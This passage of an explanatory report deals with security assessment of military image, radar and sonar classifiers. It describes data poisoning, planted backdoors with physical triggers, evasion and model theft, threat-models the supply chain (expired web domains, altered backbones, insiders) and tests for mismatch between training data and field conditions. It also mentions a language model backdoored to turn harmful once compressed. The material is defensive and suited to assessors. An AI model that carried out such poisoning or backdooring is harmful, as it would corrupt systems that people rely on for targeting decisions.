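# Training data, architecture and model weights as attack surfaces in military sensing classifiers

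## What a learned classifier in a military sensor is made of

A learned classifier is a computer model that assigns a sensor reading to one of a fixed set of classes, such as truck or tank. A training procedure computes its decision rule from examples that people have labelled, so nobody writes the rule by hand. Armed forces use such classifiers to identify what a radar, camera, sonar or radio receiver has picked up. An older name for this task is automatic target recognition.

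A classifier's behaviour depends on its training data, its architecture and its weights. The training data are the labelled examples it learns from. The architecture specifies which operations the model performs and in what order. The weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that training produces, and they determine how a model with a given architecture behaves. Anyone who can alter one of these can alter the classifier's output in the field, so security engineers treat each as an attack surface, a place where an adversary can get at a system. Carelessness can do the same damage as sabotage, for example when a tired contractor puts the wrong label on a folder of images. Whoever approves the sensor for use therefore needs an assurance case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use) that covers the model's origins as well as its test scores.

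As an invented example, a small reconnaissance drone carries a classifier that sorts vehicles into five classes: tank, armoured personnel carrier, military truck, civilian truck and civilian car. Its developer has 20,000 training images from its own test flights, a contractor and public collections on the web. The developer downloaded a pre-trained backbone, the large front part of a neural network that somebody else has already trained on everyday photographs, and added a small final part for the five classes. An engineer then compressed the weights to fit the drone's onboard chip.

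That recipe is ordinary. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes how the civilian habit of relying on open datasets and pre-trained models is spreading to military work, because working without them takes a great deal of time and is sometimes impossible. For their experiments, Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 images from public online material, with 2,438 marked objects in three classes (civilian car, military truck and military tank). They trained two pre-trained networks further on these images, and both reached an F1 score between 94% and 95% on untampered test images (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of objects found). Those scores are high, but the material was fairly easy. Liezenga and colleagues warn that the set is small, lacks variety and shows its vehicles relatively large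 in the picture. The drone's developer has almost fourteen times as many images, but they may not show the right things.

### From the sensor to the operator

For each frame, the camera's chip turns light into a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. On the drone, a detector, which is a model that locates objects, draws a box round a vehicle. The software cuts the box out, and a separate classifier names the vehicle. The networks in the TNO experiments locate and name objects in a single step.

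Next, the preprocessing software shrinks or stretches the cut-out to a standard size, say 224 by 224 pixels, and rescales the pixel values to the range used in training. If the training software stored colours in the order red, green, blue and the onboard software delivers them as blue, green, red, the classifier gives worse answers without any error message. Preprocessing code therefore counts among the model artefacts, the files that carry the model, along with the weights, the architecture graph and every converted or compiled version.

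The classifier takes in the 150,528 numbers of the standard-size image and outputs five scores that add up to 1, perhaps 0.81 for military truck, 0.12 for civilian truck and 0.07 spread over the other three classes. A classifier of this simple kind has no "none of these" option, so even when the image shows a haystack, it divides the whole score among the five vehicles. The label with the highest score then goes to an operator's screen or to a fusion system, software that combines reports from several sensors into one picture. A fusion system that receives only the label and the score can't check them against the image, so it can't detect a wrong label from that report alone.

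### From the first image to the installed file

Most of what an assessor needs to know about the model is how it was made. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), a paper by US defence and intelligence researchers, divides the usual pipeline into data collection, feature engineering (choosing which properties of the raw data the model will use), training with validation and testing, and deployment. It criticised research on defences at the time for looking almost only at the finished model. It argues that tampering at an early stage affects every later stage, so custody of the data and labels matters as much as the model does.

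The drone's classifier starts with the collection of the 20,000 images. Labellers then give each image one of the five class names, which can mean deciding whether a tarpaulin-covered lorry is military or civilian. In practice, the developer chooses an architecture by choosing a backbone to download, and the download includes a stranger's weights as well as the structure. The developer then trains the network on most of the images and holds some back for testing. An engineer converts the result for the onboard chip, and a technician installs the file on the drone. Different people have access at each of these stages.

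Conversion to lower precision deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A network with 25 million weights takes up 100 megabytes when they are stored as 32-bit numbers, but only 25 megabytes when they are rounded to 8-bit integers. Because of the rounding, the weights on the drone differ from those the developer tested. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that compressed models inherit the weaknesses of the originals and add new ones, since errors from the lower precision grow as they pass through the network. It also cites an attack in which a language model looks harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once compressed. Whether or not such an attack would work on a drone's classifier, tests should be run on the converted file that the drone will use.

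The Atlantic Council think tank's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* divides what needs protecting into training data, testing data, models, their architectures, their weights, and two kinds of software interface through which other programs use a model. Familiar measures such as access control and encryption cover many of the risks to these parts, but the report finds them inadequate against poisoned training data and hidden behaviour inside a neural network. Encryption protects a file on its way from the supplier to the drone, but it does not reveal whether the file was compromised before it was sent.

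### How training turns labelled examples into weights

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function (for instance, replacing every negative result with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. Before training, the weights in the drone's new final part are random, so the five scores are close to random guesses.

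Training corrects them by small steps. Write *x* for an image, *y* for its label and *w* for all the weights together, and let *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) be the score that the network gives to the labelled class. The usual measure of error, the loss, is

L(*w*) = average over the training examples of −ln *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*).

If an image carries the label "tank" and the network gives tank a score of 0.30, that image contributes −ln 0.30, about 1.20. The training software works out, for every weight, whether raising it a little would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

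*w* ← *w* − η ∇L(*w*),

where ∇L is the list of those slopes and η is a small step size. After one such step the score for tank might stand at 0.32 and the contribution at 1.14. In practice the software estimates the slopes from a small batch of images at a time. With batches of 32, one pass through 20,000 images takes 625 steps, and 30 passes, the number in the TNO experiments, take 18,750.

Training has no source of truth other than the labels, so a wrong label changes the weights in the same way as a correct one. Training also strengthens the response to any feature that lowers the loss, whatever the reason. If every tank in the 20,000 images happens to stand on sandy ground, sand helps to predict "tank", and some of the weights will come to respond to it. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use.

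### Why nobody can review the weights as code

If a programmer had written the drone's rule by hand, the code would contain a line classifying a tracked vehicle with a turret as a tank, and a reviewer could find that line, question it and correct it. A reviewer can do the same with the program that defines a network's architecture, which is often short. The weights cannot be reviewed this way, because a single weight, such as −0.0173, has no meaning of its own. It contributes to the scoring of nearly every image, and its effect depends on the values of many other weights. No line defines a tank, and if somebody had trained in an exception for tanks with a yellow square on the roof, no line would state it. Vassilev and colleagues note that outsiders can often audit open-source software, but they doubt that organisations can find vulnerabilities in a model's weights in the same way.

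That leaves testing, which covers only a sample of possible inputs. A good score on 2,000 held-back images is evidence of how the classifier handles similar images. If none of them has a yellow square on the roof, the score doesn't show how the classifier responds to yellow squares. Mathematical verification would be better because it proves a property for a whole range of inputs at once. But according to Vassilev and colleagues, it still takes a lot of computation, scales badly to large networks and handles only some of the operations they use.

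### Other sensors, other data

The drone has an ordinary camera, and camera images are the easy case. They have three colour channels, and ready-made backbones exist because the web holds so many of these images. A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, usually in a single channel, so a truck looks different when its engine is warm than when it is cold. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines radar echoes collected from a moving platform into an image that resembles a photograph only at a glance. Metal corners appear as bright points, grainy noise covers the whole image, and a vehicle's pattern can change considerably when the viewing angle shifts by a few degrees.

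Sonar classifiers work on sound, often after software has turned the recording into a picture of frequency against time. The temperature and depth of the water alter the sound before it reaches the sensor. Radio-signal classifiers take a stream of paired numbers that describe the wave's strength and phase, and identify the type of signal or the transmitter. Engineers can simulate radio signals in bulk, so simulated training data are common. For SAR and sonar, real labelled recordings of military targets are scarce, and their owners rarely share them.

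Vassilev and colleagues count SAR and infrared as image data and hold that their taxonomy of attacks applies to all types of data. Defences transfer less well between data types. Most of the backdoor countermeasures they review come from work on camera images with fixed-pattern triggers, and Shipp and colleagues report that most defences that did well on images and spam had limited success in protecting computer networks. An assessor of a sonar classifier can therefore use the taxonomy's terms, but should ask for new evidence that a given check works on sound.

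### Four attacks and one accident

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to make the model useless (an availability breakdown), to make it give wrong outputs that suit the attacker (an integrity violation) or to extract information from it (a privacy compromise). An attacker may control the training data, the model's weights, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, or may only be able to submit queries and read the outputs. The taxonomy lists separately the restriction that some attackers can change training examples but not their labels. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about its internals. The white-box assumption serves mainly for worst-case testing, but it is plausible for a drone that may come down behind enemy lines.

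| Term | What it would look like on the drone | Place in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Somebody relabels a share of the tank images as civilian trucks before training | Training stage; availability or integrity |
| Backdoor | Any vehicle with a certain painted panel comes out as a civilian car | Planted before fielding, used afterwards; integrity |
| Evasion | A crew covers its tank with a pattern that confuses an untampered classifier | Deployment stage; integrity |
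| Model theft | An adversary feeds images to a captured drone and builds a working copy from its answers | Deployment stage; privacy, as "model extraction" |
| Unrepresentative data | The training images contain no snow, and the classifier fails in winter | Outside the taxonomy |

Poisoning is a method of attack that can produce a backdoor, but a poisoner may only want to make the classifier perform badly. Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary accuracy figures usually expose this. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a pattern, object or signal feature that seldom occurs otherwise, so ordinary accuracy can stay high. The attacker cares about the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data or by altering the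 weights or architecture. NIST calls direct changes to the weights "model poisoning". The narrower usage, which keeps "poisoning" for data and labels, suits an assessor better because screening the images cannot reveal a change to the weights file.

Evasion and a backdoor can look identical from the air, because in both cases a vehicle carries an odd patch and the classifier mislabels it. Liezenga and colleagues consider the printed patch the most plausible backdoor trigger in a military setting, since an enemy can fix one to a tank or a building without breaking into a network. Evasion exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, whereas a backdoor has to be planted in the model. If the backdoor came in with the training data, retraining on clean images from a clean starting point should remove it, but the drone would still be open to evasion. Model theft doesn't change the drone's classifier.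 It matters here mainly as preparation for evasion, because an attacker can use a close copy of the model to work out evasive patterns.

It is hard to say how often these attacks happen to military sensors. The real poisoning incidents listed by Vassilev and colleagues involve an early chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from what the public sent them. They judge poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over the training process. A classifier trained once, in private, is less exposed than those services were, though the drone's web images and downloaded backbone both come from outside sources.

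Training data can also cause errors without an adversary, when the images do not match the targets, sensor settings, terrain, weather and viewing angles for which the system is meant to work. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out because their subject is attack, but an assessor has to consider them, and they are harder to tell apart from attacks than the taxonomy suggests. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Suppose a test shows that the drone's classifier calls any vehicle beside a red oil drum a military truck. Somebody may have planted the drums in the training images, or the contractor may have photographed all its trucks at the same fuel depot.

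## Working out who could tamper with it, and where

Testing alone won't show whether somebody planted the red oil drums in the drone's training images, so it helps to know who could have. Before ordering any tests, an assessor should draw up a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they can reach and what they could do with it. The threat model shows which tests are worth the money.

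### Drawing up the list

The assessor starts by following the classifier from the first image to the installed file and listing, for each stage, every supplier and every person or automated account with permission to write to the data, code or weights. The storage system's access settings and change log are better sources for this than an organisation chart, which doesn't show forgotten accounts or shared passwords. If a supplier can't produce these records, the assessor reports that as a finding.

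Suppose that 11,000 of the drone's 20,000 training images came from the developer's test flights, 5,000 from the contractor and 4,000 from the web. The contractor's staff labelled all the images, and the developer trained the network on rented machines.

The list also has to include anyone who had access to the drone's images before the drone project began, since some of the images may be older than the project. The legal scholar Samuel White argues in *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), an essay for Articles of War, a West Point forum on the law of war, that data poisoning is mainly a peacetime activity, carried out long before anyone uses the system.

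The Atlantic Council advises organisations to "know your supplier" by checking the security practices of everyone in the supply chain, but somebody could still tamper with files between suppliers. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and model files, assumes the supplier's own machines are secure and lists three other places where somebody could swap a file: in transit, on the public hub that distributes it, and in the user's own storage. It is easy to overlook the user's storage, where a backbone that was clean when downloaded may have sat for months on a server that many employees can write to.

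The list pairs each name with what that person could change. Besides the data, labels and weights, this can include adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) and stored portions of a dataset, both of which Cisco (2025) lists in its taxonomy of threats to the AI supply chain. Code needs its own entry. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a developer who alters the wrapper, the code around a model that handles its inputs and outputs. The weights file still matches the original exactly, but the system behaves differently.

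Then the assessor asks whether the attacker could later show the trigger to the sensor. According to *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, a trigger must be rare in normal use and something the adversary can control where the system operates. IARPA's example is a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. A painted panel on a truck roof meets both conditions, but a faint change to individual pixels does so only if the attacker can get into the drone's video stream. Liezenga and colleagues consider that unrealistic because armed forces protect their imaging equipment strictly, but an assessor should check that this is true of the particular drone. Even where no trigger is possible, the route stays on the list, because an attacker who only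 wants the classifier to perform badly doesn't need one.

The last step is to rank the routes of attack. Without incident statistics for military classifiers, any probability would be a guess, so it is better to rank routes by what an attacker would need. A route belongs near the top if one person could use it alone, if ordinary test scores would look normal afterwards, and if the attacker could present the trigger. It also matters whether the attacker could rehearse. Liezenga and colleagues found that the success of their patch attack varied erratically with the settings, and they presume that a real adversary would have no opportunity for the necessary trial and error. That is reasonable for an outsider who slips images into somebody else's dataset, but not for the publisher of a backbone, who can train and test it as often as he likes before uploading it.

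### Images from the web

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could do this.

Carlini and colleagues' main answer depends on how large image collections are distributed. For reasons of storage, privacy or copyright, the maintainer often publishes only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains later expire, and anyone who buys one can change the pictures at its addresses, but not the captions in the list. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different pictures at the same address. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

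Older collections are more exposed. The share of data on expired domains ranged from 0.09% in a collection published in 2023 to 6.48% in a set of celebrity faces from 2010. New collections are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these collections, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. In six months they counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they did no harm because they returned only error messages. They then replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M on their own machines and trained a model on the altered dataset. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified a particular picture they had chosen in advance. A drone hardly ever sees the same picture twice,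 so we can infer little from this result about vehicles in the field.

A related method, frontrunning, works against sources that publish copies on a schedule. Wikipedia's moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before a scheduled copy stays in that copy permanently. This matters more for models trained on text than for the drone.

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had tampered with training images by taking over the domains that host them. They looked for domains that had changed hands and whose pictures had also changed. They found one in a collection of 3.3 million images, where the new owner was serving advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. This is decent evidence that nobody had used this method against these two collections up to 2022, but it doesn't cover other methods or collections.

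Their remedy for split-view poisoning is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of every picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets they had warned about adopted their scheme for integrity checks, but three large collections published afterwards still came without hashes. Websites also resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons, and a strict check would reject the more than two-fifths of LAION-400M images that had changed measurably within months.

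If 1% of the drone's 4,000 web images were on expired domains, 40 images would be exposed. Nobody seems to have measured the share for collections of military vehicles, where a single enthusiast's website may supply hundreds of images. The developer can block most of this route by keeping one downloaded copy, with its date and the image addresses, and never fetching the images again, because a domain bought after that date can't affect the drone.

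### Labels, borrowed models and rented machines

The contractor is better placed to tamper with the data than anyone who buys domains. Its staff can change the labels on all 20,000 images and can also alter the 5,000 images it supplied. The TNO patch attack required changing both images and labels. An assessor should ask whether the contractor passed work on to another firm, and whether the records show who labelled each image. If they do, the assessor can trace a cluster of wrong labels to a person, though the errors may only be due to tiredness.

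The backbone's publisher set every weight in it, and somebody else may also have uploaded an altered copy under a nearly identical name. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's programme on hidden backdoors, describes how researchers demonstrated this with a language model. It also notes that malicious actors have placed models carrying harmful code in public repositories. The developer should therefore be able to name the backbone's exact publisher and version, not just the site it came from.

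Training on rented machines also puts a model at risk from the provider's other customers. Reese and colleagues recount how researchers from the security firm Wiz got into SAP's AI platform through careless settings and insecure defaults, moved through the shared infrastructure and reached customers' private files. Wiz gained access to private models on Hugging Face, a widely used model hub, in a similar way, and an attacker with that access could have altered them. Wiz was looking for vulnerabilities, however, and the report doesn't describe anyone using them to plant a backdoor. Training in-house removes the risk from other customers, but intruders could still break in.

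Software libraries belong on the list too. In 2022 somebody compromised a component that PyTorch, a very common training library, depends on. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, the compromise enabled the theft of SSH keys, which are login credentials for other machines. The attack didn't alter a model, but stolen credentials can give an outsider write access.

### Insiders

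The most widely reported case of insider interference involves ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It sued a former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he deliberately attacked the infrastructure it used to train a large language model (Insurance Journal, 2024). According to the company, he tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated, and the damage was limited to one team's research (TechNode, 2024).

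Two years later, the parties still disagree about what happened. According to Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, Tian admits that he stopped a colleague's jobs about five times in ten days with a program he had asked GPT to write, but denies that this was poisoning. Yang also reports that the court of first instance treated the matter as a breach of contract and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan. ByteDance has appealed, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

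Former colleagues give a longer account in a technical report. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises it and warns that it presents only one side. The colleagues date the first interference to March 2024 and the last to 30 July, and say they found scripts in his directory that spoiled training runs while imitating hardware faults. According to iFeng's summary, they also allege that he gave colleagues an openly available image generator to test and presented it as his own project's model. He had not publicly responded to the report when Huxiu and Yang wrote.

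In all of these accounts, an intern was able to interfere with other people's training runs, and if the colleagues are right, it took over four months to catch him. None of the accounts describes a hidden trigger. An assessor can ask for the training logs and look at how the team explained each failed run. The alleged model swap is a reason to check that the file under test is the one the team trained.

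Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports a more recent case with a harsher outcome, Beijing's first criminal conviction for damaging an AI model. The defendant, an algorithm engineer, received five years and ten months in prison and must pay his employer about 204,000 yuan.

Most of the other insider cases that Reese and colleagues list are thefts. In one, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a court sentenced a former Google engineer to just under a year for stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied more than 500 files. His case shows how much an insider can access, but it isn't an example of tampering because he altered nothing.

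### Scenes staged for the camera

An adversary can also influence the training data without altering any files, by arranging what the camera sees. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an adversary might fix patches to vehicles or buildings that it expects the defender to film. But the labels come from the defender's side, and an honest labeller will label a patched truck as a truck. The adversary can therefore at most get the classifier to associate the patch with trucks, which could still be useful if the patch later appears on a tank.

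It isn't known whether this would work. Liezenga and colleagues inserted their patches digitally and say it isn't yet clear that physical ones would have the same effect. The drone's test flights took place over the developer's own range, where an enemy would need a helper on the ground to place them. An enemy would have a better chance later, if units send footage from operations home for retraining.

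### How likely is any of this?

People who have studied the question disagree, partly because they count different things as evidence. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and supports this with four cases, none of which involves a military sensor. Two are real manipulations: users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, and a Russian-linked network places slanted material where language models may pick it up. The other two are research studies, one by Carlini and colleagues on LAION and Wikipedia, which did not poison anyone's data, and one on models that set doses of the drug warfarin.

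In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army judge advocate writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should poison adversaries' training data as covert action. He considers a compromised engineer on the other side the surest way to do this, though also the hardest and riskiest, and mentions laboratories, contractors and data repositories as other points of entry. He writes that "this is not hypothetical," but follows the claim with a statistic about where Chinese doctoral students settle rather than an actual case. The essay is better evidence of interest in poisoning than of its use. Still, if an American officer recommends it openly, people elsewhere have probably thought of it too.

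Some incidents in this literature involve no known tampering. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article presents this serious error as an example of the danger of mixing data from different sources.

However, Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". They ran their programme's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They add that this does not guarantee safety, and they are right, because detection methods can miss a backdoor and military models are unlikely to be in public repositories. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that the attack they tested is practical, since it worked only after they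 had altered and mislabelled a large share of the training images, which an inspection or an ordinary test could reveal. But they tested it on object detectors, and they point out that published attacks on pure image classifiers need far fewer altered images. The drone uses a pure image classifier, so their doubts are less reassuring here.

The record so far favours the sceptics. Insiders do sabotage training, and criminals do put malicious code into model files, but a planted trigger in a fielded military sensor remains a scenario in all of these works. A backdoor is still worth considering, because an intelligence service that had planted one would be unlikely to disclose it. But the record is a reason to start with access rights, logs and file custody, which also protect against the attacks known to happen.

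For the drone, the staff who convert and install the weights rank first, because either could act alone and the technician who installs them handles the file after the last test. The backbone's publisher ranks second because it could have rehearsed the attack. In the table, "documented" means the tampering has happened outside research, "demonstrated" means researchers have shown it can be done, and "scenario" means somebody has described it. The column on triggers assumes that the person tampering is working for the enemy.

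| Rank | Route | What they could change | Could the enemy show the trigger? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's own staff, including the conversion engineer and the technician | Data, labels, code, weights, installed file | Yes, a painted panel | Sabotage of training documented; planted trigger a scenario |
| 2 | Publisher of the backbone, or somebody who uploaded an altered copy | Weights and accompanying code | Yes, if it survives the developer's further training | Malicious code documented; altered weights demonstrated |
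| 3 | Contractor and any firm it passed work to | All labels; pictures in 5,000 images | Yes, a painted panel | Scenario for military data |
| 4 | Other customers or intruders on the rented machines | Data, code, weights | Yes, a painted panel | Break-in demonstrated; tampering a scenario |
| 5 | Authors of software libraries | Code; other files through stolen credentials | Yes, but only with further access | Theft of credentials documented |
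| 6 | Buyers of expired web domains | Pictures in some of the 4,000 web images, not labels | Yes, but with little chance to rehearse | Demonstrated; searched for in two collections and not found |
| 7 | Enemy staging scenes for the camera | What the pictures show, not labels | Yes, the same patch again | Scenario; move up if operational footage goes into retraining |

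## Testing whether the training data match the conditions of use

Every attack in the threat model requires someone who can influence the data, the code or the weights. But a classifier can fail just as badly without tampering if its makers collected training data in one situation and its users deploy it in another. When an image is unlike any in the training data, the label the classifier scores highest may be little better than a guess.

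An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program failed in this way. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program's first data came from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant and had only one surface-to-surface missile to find. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%.

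That 90% was the program's estimate of its own reliability, not a score from an earlier test. Military Times, which dates the case to 2021, writes that the program reached 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test with a different sensor, not a battlefield. He didn't say how many images were used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change caused the poor performance.

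Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, has performed worse in some settings than in others. According to the Kyiv Independent, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven's software about 60%, and that the software's figure fell to 30% in snow. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. These percentages come without image counts or a definition of success, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

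*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that Maven's software wasn't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The American team gathered more satellite images and retrained the software overnight, and it began to find the tanks on the road to Kyiv. Manson doesn't give its accuracy before or after the retraining, and according to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre long afterwards. Unfamiliar surroundings also don't explain every error. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, but that figure can't be attributed to the location without a better score from somewhere else.

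An enemy can exploit such a gap without touching the model. If it guesses that the drone's training images show no snow, it can move its tanks after a snowfall. If the military trucks in the images all stand on sand, it can park its own in a town. It only needs to know which conditions the training data cover poorly, and it can learn this in several ways. Newspapers have printed Maven's figure for snow, anyone can browse the websites that supplied 4,000 of the drone's images, and the enemy could test a captured drone in one condition after another. This is closest to evasion, but the enemy doesn't have to work out any pattern. An enemy who can choose the conditions will choose ones in which the classifier does badly, so average performance over the expected weather overstates how well the classifier will work in use.

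### Writing down the conditions and counting the images

Before looking at the dataset, the assessor should get a written description of the operating conditions (the targets, sensor settings and surroundings the system is meant for) from the unit that will fly the drone. An assessor who looks at the dataset first can easily overlook conditions it leaves out, such as mud when the pictures all show sand.

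For the drone, the list might contain the five vehicle classes, four kinds of ground (sand, grass, town and snow), three bands of viewing angle and three kinds of light, which makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations. Each entry needs a definition strict enough that two people would sort the same image the same way. The condition of the target and of the sensor also belongs on the list. Maven's software struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that sea spray on the lens of a small unmanned boat could interrupt the tracking of a ship.

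Next, the assessor counts the images in each combination. The table shows these counts for the drone's 20,000 training images. The numbers are invented, and the table includes only the class and the ground to keep it short.

| Class | Sand | Grass | Town | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 3,610 | 240 | 150 | 0 |
| Armoured personnel carrier | 2,900 | 700 | 400 | 0 |
| Military truck | 2,600 | 800 | 600 | 0 |
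| Civilian truck | 500 | 1,400 | 2,100 | 0 |
| Civilian car | 390 | 1,160 | 2,450 | 0 |

The snow column is empty, so images held back from this collection can't test the drone in snow. A less obvious fault is that vehicle type correlates with terrain. Of the 10,000 images on sand, 9,110 show a military vehicle, and of the 10,000 images elsewhere, 7,110 show a civilian one. Answering "military" for sand and "civilian" for everything else would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "military". Sand is therefore a likely shortcut, and an assessor can find this with a spreadsheet before anyone trains a model.

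The assessor should also count distinct vehicles, sites and dates, because the 3,610 pictures of tanks on sand might show two tanks filmed on three afternoons. Many of the web images will have no recorded date or viewing angle. An image shouldn't count as coverage of a condition unless someone can establish that it was taken under that condition.

A gap in the training data at one viewing angle matters less if a nearby angle is well covered. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured this effect on ATRNet-STAR, a public collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models at four depression angles (how far below the horizontal the radar looks). Each network was trained on 230 images per class, whichever angles they came from. Average accuracy was 71% to 89% at the training angles, but 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26%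 at 45°.

Individual results varied widely around these averages, from under 37% to over 72% for the same 15° gap, depending on which angles were involved. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Tested at 45°, a network trained only on images from 30° reached 71.0%, while one whose training images were split between 15° and 30° reached 63.9%. Shaya didn't test whether adding images from more angles would help, which a developer with the budget to collect them would want to know.

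A gap in the training data that affects only some classes can do more harm than one that affects them all. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 classes had training images at the test angle and the other ten had images only at an angle 45° away. The network recognised 9.0% of the test images of those ten classes and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30 vehicles, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. When no class had training images at the test angle, it recognised 22.4%. Shaya suspects that the network uses the appearance of the angle as a clue to the class. Shaya also calls the misidentifications confident, but the experiment counted labels and did not report confidence scores.

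If the effect carries over from radar angles to snow, partly fixing the training data could make the drone's classifier worse. For example, the developer might add winter pictures of trucks and cars, which are easy to get, but none of tanks. The classifier would then associate snow with trucks and cars, and might miss more tanks in snow than before.

Developers also fill gaps with synthetic images, and the assessor should count these separately. For radar, the leading comparison set is SAMPLE (synthetic and measured paired labeled experiment), which matches measured images with computed ones. Even matched images differ, and *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the differences to limits in the electromagnetic calculation, the data processing and the method of forming the image.

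Peng and colleagues provide an indirect measure of the gap between synthetic and measured images. They used a substitute model to compute disturbances that would fool eleven classifiers trained on measured images. The best method succeeded about 80% of the time on average when the attacker worked from measured images, and about 40% of the time when the attacker had only synthetic ones. These figures describe evasion attacks, so they don't show how much accuracy a classifier loses if it is trained on synthetic images and then used on measured ones. An assessor needs to know that loss for the model at hand, and can find it only by testing on measured images.

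### Holding out whole sites, sensors and dates

Developers usually obtain test images by setting aside a random share of the collection. With sensor data, this inflates the classifier's score. A drone's camera records many pictures a second, so a random split puts one frame of a parked truck in the training set and the next, almost identical frame in the test set. Shaya warns of the same problem with radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions. If the developer split the data at random, the assessor should treat the score as an upper limit.

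A better test holds out all the data from one site. The developer trains on the other sites, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each site. The developer needs to do the same for cameras and dates, and for individual vehicles if there are only a few. If the crew flew over each site on a single day with a single camera, a drop in accuracy could come from the site, the date or the camera, as in the Air Force test.

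These runs test models closely related to the drone's classifier rather than the classifier itself, because developers usually train the final version on all their data. The assessor therefore also needs new images, from a place and a day that are both absent from the training data, and should run them through the converted model file that the drone will carry.

Measured accuracy can depend heavily on how the data are split between training and testing. Shaya trained a modern image network on ATRNet-STAR vehicles in two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network correctly identified 96.8% of held-back images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of images from a factory, an urban area and woodland. The dataset's makers had obtained between 12.9% and 33.6% with other networks on the same split, so the drop isn't specific to Shaya's training. The test is harsh, since sandstone and bare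 soil are poor preparation for a city, and a careful developer would collect more scenes. Even so, a developer who tested only on the two training scenes would have had no warning of the low accuracy elsewhere.

### How many images each slice needs

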